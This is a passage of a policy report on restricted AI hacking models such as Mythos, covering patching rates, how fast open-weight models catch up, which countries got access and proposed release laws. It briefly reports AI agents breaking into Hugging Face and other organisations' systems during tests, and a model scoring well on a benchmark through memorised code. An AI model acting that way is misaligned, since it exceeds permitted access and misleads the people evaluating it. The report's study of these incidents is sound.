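| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

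In May, Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to timing, because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. By November, that period had long passed for the first 1,596 flaws. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, 61% of them would still have been open more than five months later. Duplicates and unannounced fixes could lower that share, but some of the patches must have fixed flaws reported after May, which would raise it.

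Anthropic wrote in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws already patched, so it would leave out those taking longer to fix. Anthropic also counts a flaw as patched once maintainers release a fix, but a hospital, for example, stays exposed until it installs that fix.

### Who did the counting

Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that the company was asking people to trust data it would not release. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

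The November figures largely support his complaint about patching, but there is less support for his doubts about the model's ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. The research group Epoch AI suggests that people disagreed because they were judging different versions. It says an earlier version of Mythos Preview was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so some sceptics were right about the version they had in mind, but the April version was much better at developing exploits.

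Six outside security firms hired by Anthropic check many of the flaws before maintainers see them. By November they had reviewed 6,376 of Claude's 37,966 candidate findings and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. The 94.2% includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will not fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Anthropic sent most of its reports to maintainers without this check, sometimes because maintainers had asked for them.

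Maintainers tend to rate the flaws as less serious than Claude does. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the ratings in September for findings that both had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, but anyone can repeat the comparison using Anthropic's public ledger.

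Garrity also found only 202 fixes in that ledger, compared with Anthropic's headline count of 421. Missing entries may explain part of the difference, since the ledger grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 by November. Another 18 flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them, so waiting to verify a finding can make the report useless.

In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of its reports were duplicates, and it published the correction. Outsiders can check much less about the 10,000 flaws that partners found in their own software.

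### The government's clearinghouse

The government launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse required by Executive Order 14409, on 14 July. White House (2026) promised that it would receive and patch vulnerabilities "at a speed and scale never seen before". ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) describes a more modest system, software that takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Qualifying reports become cases in the system that CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, already used to coordinate disclosure.

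If Anthropic, OpenAI and a Chinese laboratory all find the same flaw, removing duplicates saves a volunteer from reading three reports about it, but someone still has to write the patch. Mondaq's *The White House's "Gold Eagle" Cybersecurity Initiative* quotes Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who criticised the June order against Anthropic, as saying, "The bottleneck was never knowing about more bugs." It also points out that participation is voluntary and that the clearinghouse cannot make anyone fix anything.

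Neither the White House nor CISA appears to have published how many flaws Gold Eagle has handled or how many of those have been patched. Gold Eagle may be doing well, but Anthropic's figures, despite their faults, give outsiders much more to judge by.

CISA has a stronger tool in a separate directive, BOD 26-04, which gives federal agencies as little as three days to fix critical flaws. No AI developer could require its customers to fix their software by such a deadline. However, the directive does not cover ordinary private hospitals, and agencies cannot install a patch until one has been written.

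### How soon open models catch up

AISI calls the time until open models match closed ones "preparation time" for defenders. It measured this time in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

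AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a single flaw, and it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. No staff or software defended the simulated network, so a well-defended company would be harder to attack.

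CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, likewise rated GLM-5.2's cyber skills as similar to those of Opus 4.6. One attempt at the network cost about $46 with the open model, compared with $85 for either Opus model, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make nearly twice as many attempts with the open model.

Both Opus models were weaker than Mythos Preview, so these results did not show when an open model would catch up with Mythos. The next candidate was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that could run an attacker's code on the target, whereas the strongest models produced one for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

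Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which only a few closed models had done before. TechInformed reports that Moonshot then published the weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so few people can run it on their own hardware, but criminals can rent computers to run it.

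In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, slightly above the 83.8% scored by Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was much worse than Mythos 5 at using flaws, completing 130 tasks in a six-hour test of building attacks, compared with 247 for Mythos 5.

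The CyberGym result may also overstate GLM-5.3's ability to find new flaws. The security company Irregular tested the model on flaws planted in open-source code and found that remembered code had contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by noticing what has changed, but this does not help it find a new one. Irregular had seen closed models do this too. In Irregular's separate attack simulations, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios, the best result the company had recorded for an open model.

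Anthropic's tests suggest that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on the V8 flaws, and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, about four months before GLM-5.3, and predicted in June that other companies would need another 6 to 12 months to match it. Anthropic has a commercial reason to warn about a free competitor, but it gains little by admitting that the competitor matched its own model.

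A broader measure puts GLM-5.3 further behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combines several tests into an index for Epoch AI, on which GLM-5.3 scored the same as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that was before Mythos Preview appeared. A head start of four to seven months fits all of these results reasonably well, though its length depends on whether attackers need to find flaws, write exploits or carry out a whole attack.

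The remaining gap can still matter a lot because closed models improve quickly. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* At that rate, a model four to seven months behind could handle tasks about a third to just over half as long as those the leading closed models could. Defenders had also had access to Mythos 5 since June, so in August these partners still had a better model than any that attackers could download.

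US government review does little to slow the release of open models, because the White House's voluntary framework excludes them. Extending the framework could delay an American open model, but the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot would have little reason to volunteer. Z.ai did stage access to GLM-5.3 on its own initiative. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company gave the model to selected security partners in controlled environments.

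Open models also help defenders who are not on any list of approved users for restricted models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Z.ai has published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux. But defenders still have to fix the vulnerabilities. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a critic named Papadatos observed that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

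### Leaks

An attacker who gains access to a restricted model does not have to wait for an open one. Anthropic had admitted or approved about 200 organisations by June, and each has employees and contractors whose accounts someone could steal or borrow. The US officials' suspicions about a South Korean member show that a controller has to trust many organisations it cannot supervise closely, though not that anyone misused the model.

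The developer can close a stolen account once it notices the theft, but an attacker could also steal the list of flaws without using the model. More than 4,000 reported flaws have no patch that Anthropic knows of, and it has many more candidates that nobody has reviewed. Whoever runs a programme like Glasswing has to protect that list as carefully as the model.

### A worked example

The speed of patching gives an estimate of the value of a head start. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders get a model on day 0 and patch half of the remaining flaws every *h* days. The share of the original flaws still open on day *t* is then (½)<sup>*t*/*h*</sup>.

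If *h* is 60 days, a 30-day head start leaves about 71% of the flaws unfixed, and a 90-day head start leaves about 35%. If an equally capable open-weight model appears on day 45, when about 59% are still unfixed, keeping the first model restricted until day 90 gives defenders no further protection against attackers who use the open-weight one. The restriction would still help against attackers who cannot run the open-weight model, or if that model were slightly less capable than the first.

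A leak also shortens the time defenders have. In 2023, the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA leaked about a week after its announcement, although Meta had offered them only to approved researchers. If the withheld model leaked as quickly, about 92% of the flaws would still be unfixed.

The assumed patching rate matters as much as the length of the hold:

| Time in which half of the remaining flaws are patched | Open on day 30 | Open on day 45 | Open on day 90 | Open on day 120 |
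|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 35% | 13% | 6% |
| 60 days | 71% | 59% | 35% | 25% |
| 230 days | 91% | 87% | 76% | 70% |

The 230-day rate is a rough estimate from Anthropic's open-source figures, based on the generous assumption that every patch so far fixed a flaw reported by 22 May. At that rate, 70% of the flaws would still be open even after a four-month head start, which is about the lead Mythos Preview had over GLM-5.3 at writing exploits.

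Partners that can fix their own code are probably closer to the top row. In the three weeks before Anthropic's May update, business customers used its Claude Security product to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own software. They used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. Over a longer period, maintainers had patched only 97 of the open-source flaws in Anthropic's count. The flaws may have differed in severity, but Anthropic attributed much of the gap to companies being able to fix their own code without going through volunteers.

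A good early-access list needs partners that can fix code quickly and that together cover most of the important software. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws, and companies that patch at the 30-day rate can reach only 400 of them. On day 45, about 140 of those 400 will still be open and the other 600 will be unpatched, so 74% of the total remains open. That is worse than having every flaw patched at the slower 60-day rate.

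Paying for repairs could also achieve more than waiting longer. If extra engineers moved volunteer projects from the 230-day rate to the 60-day rate, the share of flaws still unfixed on day 45 would fall from 87% to 59%. Without those engineers, defenders would need a head start of about 170 days to get the same result. Anthropic committed far more to usage credits for Mythos Preview than to open-source security organisations, which looks like the wrong balance because flaws are easier to find than to fix.

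These percentages measure open flaws, which are only part of the risk. An attacker may need just one of the remaining flaws, and many flaws would never be useful to anyone. Attack counts would not show how much the restriction helped either, because nobody can observe how many attacks there would have been if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Epoch AI found a spike in vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 major software makers and projects, but it attributes at least some of the spike to flaws becoming easier to find. Disclosures can rise because defenders are finding and reporting more flaws.

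### What the controller can change

Some limits apply whether a developer or the government controls access. Neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department can recall Kimi K3, and putting an official in charge of the early-access list does not give volunteer defenders more time. Neither a developer nor the government can make a private hospital install a patch merely by controlling who uses a model.

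Whoever controls access to a model decides which partners get access, whether they can fix the flaws they find, and whether anyone pays for the fixes. Developers know what their models can do, while officials may know more about which power company or water utility is most exposed. Officials can also order federal agencies to patch their systems. Anthropic has published more evidence about its results than the government has about Gold Eagle, but a government could easily publish as much.

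Whoever controls access also decides when defenders can start work. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 for 13 days at the government's request. At the 60-day patching rate, 86% of the flaws would still be open after that time, so the delay was probably more useful for testing the model than for repairing software. Executive Order 14409 could have a larger effect, because it gives the government access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. If an equivalent open model appeared 45 days after the government got access, those partners could have as few as 15 days to fix flaws. About 84% of the flaws would then still be open, compared with 59% if partners had started on the first day, unless officials had used the first month to find flaws and get them fixed.

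## Countries and organisations left off the early-access lists

An early-access list protects some people who are not on it. When Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to fix flaws in Firefox, anyone who updated the browser benefited. But Mozilla had no reason to check the tax system of a Welsh council, the payment software of a Japanese bank or the ageing network of a rural American hospital. Attackers with a comparable model could look for flaws in all three. The people who run such systems have little say in who gets a model and when, though they have a large stake in the decision.

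### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK government once had unusually good access. It set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and leading developers agreed to let it test their models before release. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in April, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. On 16 June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations that had both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

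Anthropic did not give AISI its next model, Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic announced that only a set of US organisations had the model, and that it was coordinating with the US government to give more partners access in the US and abroad.

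Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* recounts a Financial Times report that Anthropic's decision to deny Britain access to Mythos 5.1 alarmed the country's national security officials, who feared that AISI would stop getting the newest models. Some suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but they could not confirm it.

On 24 September, Politico reported a request that also covered OpenAI. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which summarised the report. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to examine new models and make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, because the developers were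 American.

Securing American systems could take far longer than finishing a review, as the slow patching of open-source flaws suggests. AISI also wanted the model for testing, so giving it access would not have left American defenders with less time, though it would have added some risk of a leak.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out two days after Mythos 5.1, and AISI did test it before release. Neither company would comment on Politico's report, so the reason for the difference is unclear. US officials had also reviewed Astra, and OpenAI may have waited for them to finish before sharing it, as the request allowed, or the request may have arrived too late to affect Astra. But AISI still had no access to Mythos 5.1 after American organisations had begun using it, and any US review before release should have been over by then.

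Kelly reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a September letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the letter as saying Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". De Zoete added that AISI could still test some of the world's most capable models before release, including Astra. The quoted passages describe a general rule against organisations outside the US, but it is unclear from them whether Anthropic or the US government made it.

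In a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), Byrne complained that the committee had asked in July to meet AISI and had only just received a reply, which proposed a date when members would be away. Parliament can at least demand answers from AISI, which it cannot do with the White House.

The United States would also be worse off if AISI could no longer test American models. Business Standard describes AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. CAISI, its US counterpart, had no permanent director in September and only a few dozen technical staff to evaluate a growing number of models, according to Enikos. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports British fears that the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier AI. If CAISI then missed a danger, no other government could catch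 it before release.

The White House may have reversed its position within weeks. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a report in The Telegraph that it did so after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. On 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that the announcement did not name every model, so it does not establish that AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

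Narayan did not treat the matter as settled, telling reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The UK is investing £1.6 billion in its own AI companies and hardware, far less than the $30 billion of computing capacity that Anthropic agreed to buy from Microsoft alone.

### The European Union and Japan

No EU body was among the first organisations to get Mythos Preview. The European Commission negotiated with Anthropic for weeks, and on 1 June it confirmed that the company had offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) reports that the two sides still had to agree on terms, including what access Anthropic would get to EU systems in return. It was sensible to be careful about this, since such access could itself create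 a security risk.

Eleven days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5. It lifted the order on 30 June, but at first only approved US organisations regained access, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026). ENISA received Mythos 5 only in September, according to *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (Business Standard, 2026). By then Mythos 5.1 had replaced it, and ENISA did not get the newer model.

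Both Anthropic and the US government contributed to this delay. Anthropic left the EU off its first list and spent months negotiating the type and scope of ENISA's access. The US restrictions made those talks harder and left foreign institutions unsure of their access even after the order ended. ENISA got access to a Mythos model five months after Anthropic's first partners did. About a month before that, Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

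Japan got access sooner, and a US official announced it before Anthropic did. The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic’s latest AI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was in Japan until 13 May, said the Japanese government and financial institutions would have Mythos within two weeks. CNA's *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month* cites a Nikkei report that Bessent had probably also told Japan's three largest banks. On 2 June, slightly later than Bessent had said, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including the Japanese government and several banks.

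Bessent made this promise before Executive Order 14409 was issued. He may have secured the places for Japan or merely passed on what Anthropic had already decided. Either way, the Japanese government had reason to think that its relations with Washington mattered for access.

Waiting for access put Japan at a disadvantage. On 22 May, its financial regulator urged institutions to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, if necessary by suspending their own systems. The major banks received an alternative in late May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security*. Because the two developers chose separately who got access, being left off one list did less harm. If one government had to approve both lists, its refusal could block access to both models.

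*Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* quotes the Japanese finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, as saying that Japan was "very grateful" for Mythos. Anthropic had no obligation to give Japan access to that model or the next one. The June order did not cover Mythos Preview, the version Japan had just received, but Japan, like every other foreign country, had no access to Mythos 5.1 at its launch.

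Most countries have had even less access because they had no members on the list. The new Glasswing members in June came from a little over 15 countries. Anyone who could buy Anthropic's ordinary plans could still use the filtered version, Fable 5.1. This included customers in the United Arab Emirates, who could not get Mythos 5.1, according to tbreak. Fable 5.1 would help them write contracts or ordinary programs, but a power company looking for ways into its own network would need a model with fewer filters.

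### Small organisations in the United States

American hospitals and banks did not face a nationality rule, but smaller ones were less likely to get on an early-access list. A rural hospital or community bank serves far fewer people than a typical Glasswing partner, even though an attack could be disastrous for its patients or customers.

In April, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed congressional staff on the threat their new models posed to critical infrastructure, including sectors with few resources, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Executive Order 14409 then gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance on getting security tools to these sectors and to state and local authorities, but it set no deadline for any hospital to receive a model.

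The order, as published in the Federal Register, also calls for the White House budget office to look for grants for applicants "developing advanced AI vulnerability detection". Such a grant could help a company build a better scanner, but a small hospital that already has a list of flaws and nobody to fix them would need a different kind.

The developers' programmes have offered small organisations mostly indirect help. When a large software company uses Mythos to fix a flaw, a community bank can install the patch. Anthropic's scanning product, Claude Security, helps small organisations less because it scans only the customer's own code, and a small hospital or bank usually buys its software from someone else. The safety of that hospital or bank therefore depends on whether its suppliers have access to such tools and use them.

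Small organisations have been able to apply directly for Anthropic's Defense Access since October. This helps a local utility with a security specialist, who now knows what documents to send, much more than it helps a clinic with a single general IT technician.

Volunteer software maintainers could apply to join Glasswing from the start. Even those who didn't apply could get more work, because Anthropic and its partners used Mythos to find flaws in open-source projects faster than volunteers could patch them.

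Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* proposes giving many more people access. It argues that AI will favour defenders only if as many of them as possible can use it, even if some criminals get it too. The article compares this with open-source software and bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Both expose weaknesses but make software more secure over time.

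This argument is strongest for organisations that can repair their systems quickly. Narayan said that a British government monitoring service had cut the time it took to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, and a team that fast could do a lot with early access. A hospital that takes months to install a patch might prefer criminals to wait longer for access, even if it had to wait too. The organisations left off the lists therefore don't all want the same release sequence, and a developer or government that wanted to consider their interests would have to ask them.

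### Whether everyone affected should have a say

The all-affected principle in democratic theory holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in making it. The principle explains why a national border seems a poor basis for deciding who gets a say in a model's release. A hospital in Leeds and one in Ohio may run the same software with the same flaw, so the timing of the release can matter equally to both.

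The main objection is that the principle covers too many people to be workable. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued that applying it consistently would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything, because almost any decision might affect almost anyone. The principle is also circular, because who is affected depends on which option wins, but someone has to decide who may vote before the result is known. A frontier model could affect anyone who relies on a computer, and nobody could organise a world vote during the 13 days of the GPT-5.6 preview.

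The philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that being affected by a decision gives anyone a right to a say in it. If four men propose to a woman, her choice will affect all four, but none of them should get a vote. A developer could say the same about customers it turns down. But the woman is deciding about her own life and doesn't endanger the men she rejects. A developer that releases a powerful hacking tool can increase the danger to people who never asked to buy it.

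A more modest version of the principle could work. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey have proposed giving people influence in proportion to their stake in a decision, which would give a hospital more influence than someone who only wants a better chatbot. A developer or government could also let representatives of small hospitals, volunteer maintainers and foreign security agencies comment on its selection criteria before a model is ready, without giving them a vote on every release. This would take time but need not delay an urgent decision.

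Neither developers nor governments have given outsiders this kind of say, and foreign organisations have had less access under government control. The first list Anthropic chose was overwhelmingly American, but the company gave AISI access in April and admitted other foreign organisations in June. After US officials became more closely involved, it released Mythos 5.1 to nobody abroad.

The difference arises partly because companies and governments have different purposes. A company can serve foreigners, and usually wants to because they pay, but it doesn't owe them or Americans a vote in its decisions. A government is designed to answer to its own citizens, so US officials could put American systems first without acting in bad faith, and their voters would probably expect them to.

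For the same reason, a small American organisation may do better under government control. A rural hospital can ask its representative in Congress, who depends on local voters, to press CISA for help, while no one at Anthropic depends on those voters. So far this advantage is mostly theoretical, because the executive order gives the hospital no right to use a model.

Foreign governments can still bargain. The UK lobbied the White House, and the EU has legal powers over companies that sell AI models in its market, which give developers a reason to listen. Lobbying works best for a country with influence in Washington, and it requires knowing whom to lobby. For about two weeks in September, British officials suspected that the US had made a request but could not confirm it. A smaller country with fewer contacts in Washington might never have learned of the request.

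## Laws and bills that define a power over release

If a published law had named who may hold a model back, and on what grounds, British officials would at least have known in September whom to ask about Mythos 5.1. The European Union and China have laws of this kind in force. In early December, the United States had only bills and drafts.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lets developers release a model without prior permission. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, but need not wait for an answer before releasing the model. The developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks, document its safety tests and report serious incidents.

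Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Its AI Office can ask for documents and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then request that the developer reduce a risk, restrict the model in the EU or withdraw it. It can fine a developer that ignores such a request up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

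The Commission must tell the developer its exact grounds and, except in urgent cases, allow at least ten working days for a reply. A developer that still objects can go to the EU's courts, which can cancel, lower or raise a fine. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation. The model stays on sale in the meantime, so a slow evaluation does not delay customers' access, but it leaves them exposed for longer if the model is dangerous.

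So far, the Commission has only asked Anthropic and OpenAI questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Two days later, the Commission was still assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

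The incidents all happened during tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Claude got into the systems of three organisations after Irregular, which was running the tests for Anthropic, mistakenly left the model connected to the real internet. The Act exempts some research on models before they go on the market, and Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Whatever the Commission decides, a case about test security will reveal little about when it would take a model off the market.

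The Act also does not help Europeans get a model that a developer withholds. The Commission can stop Anthropic from selling Mythos in the EU but cannot make Anthropic supply it, so ENISA had to negotiate for access.

### China's security assessment and filing

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They require a company to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they open a chatbot to the public, so the filing works much like a licence.

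The assessment mostly concerns content. Under the national standard, a company tests its model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including calls to overthrow the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model could pass by refusing to discuss forbidden political subjects even if it were very good at hacking into power stations' computer systems.

The measures set no deadline for the regulator to accept a filing and create no special appeal process. The regulator publishes lists of the services it has accepted, but a company still waiting may not know whether there is a problem or its filing is just in a queue.

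The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a company's internal use of its own model or a service it offers only abroad. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 to selected security partners may well have fallen outside the rules. The filing system also does not protect an American hospital from an American criminal who downloads a Chinese developer's published model weights and uses them in an attack.

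### A review by the National Security Agency

Among the American bills, the American AI Security Act comes closest to requiring approval before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. They would also have to give the agency information about the model's training, safety tests and planned release.

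The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to find out whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This review is broader than the cyber test in Executive Order 14409. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it if the government missed its deadline.

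This default protects developers from an agency that never reviews their model. It also means that a dangerous model could reach the public because the agency had too few reviewers, and the hardest models to review may be the ones with the most problems. The bill would work much better with enough reviewers than with a longer deadline. Gottheimer argues that government must keep doing this work because outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it.

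If open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, a review lasting the full sixty days would also use up roughly 30% to 50% of defenders' head start, unless they could begin work during the review. The NSA, which uses software flaws to spy on foreign systems, would have the model the whole time.

A stricter 2025 bill, S. 2938 in the US Senate, would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without complying with a Department of Energy testing programme. Violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

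### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let developers release models without prior approval but give the commerce secretary the power to stop them. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who criticised the GPT-5.6 preview, introduced the bill in July. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as part of their larger draft, the Great American AI Act.

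Section 8 covers models that present an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model would contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone build a cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

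The secretary would have to start with a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it. Before issuing one, the secretary must warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too close for that, the secretary must explain this in writing. The order must describe the danger and the conditions for ending the restriction. It lasts at most 45 days.

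To keep the restriction in place, the secretary would need to issue a final order based on a written finding of fact. The order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. A developer that violated either kind of order could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

Under these rules, the Commerce Department would have had to send the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with its preliminary reasons, to four congressional committees by 15 June. Anthropic could have asked for a hearing, with access to all the information the department had relied on, and the department would have had to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

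Anthropic would also have had a good argument at that hearing. The bill counts help with a cyber weapon only if the help "is not publicly available", and Anthropic said that Kimi K2.7, which anyone can download, could find the same flaws as Fable 5.

But even if Anthropic had applied for the hearing on the first day, the department would have had until 12 July to decide, and it lifted the actual order on 30 June. The bill also bars courts from reviewing a provisional order before a final one replaces it, unless the developer argues that the law itself is unconstitutional. An official could therefore still shut down a model for a few weeks without convincing a judge. The bill does not require provisional orders to be published, so the public might never read one that lapsed. The secretary could not, however, issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

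Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If an official tried to use export controls for that purpose, the developer could sue. This protection depends on the official's stated reason. Lutnick's June letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, and a future secretary could cite the same risk and argue that section 8 did not apply.

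Obernolte and Trahan published the larger draft in early June to get comments before introducing it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft's first part covers frontier models and CAISI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office. The draft would stop states from enforcing some of their laws on AI developers for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the ban, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would also ban state rules about transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks, but with no end date. That ban would probably override much of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

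### Asking a judge first

Anthropic wants the government to have to convince a judge before suspending a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, based on a Politico report, describes a draft bill that the company's representatives showed lawmakers in October. Independent evaluators would examine each developer and its models, and would have to report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other part of the government could suspend one.

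Under Anthropic's draft, the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. These thresholds closely resemble those in the FRONTIER Act. The important difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary shut a model down while the developer objects, whereas Anthropic's draft keeps the model available until a judge agrees to suspend it.

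Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Judges can issue emergency orders within hours, but they would have to assess technical evidence very quickly, perhaps relying only on the government's and the developer's experts.

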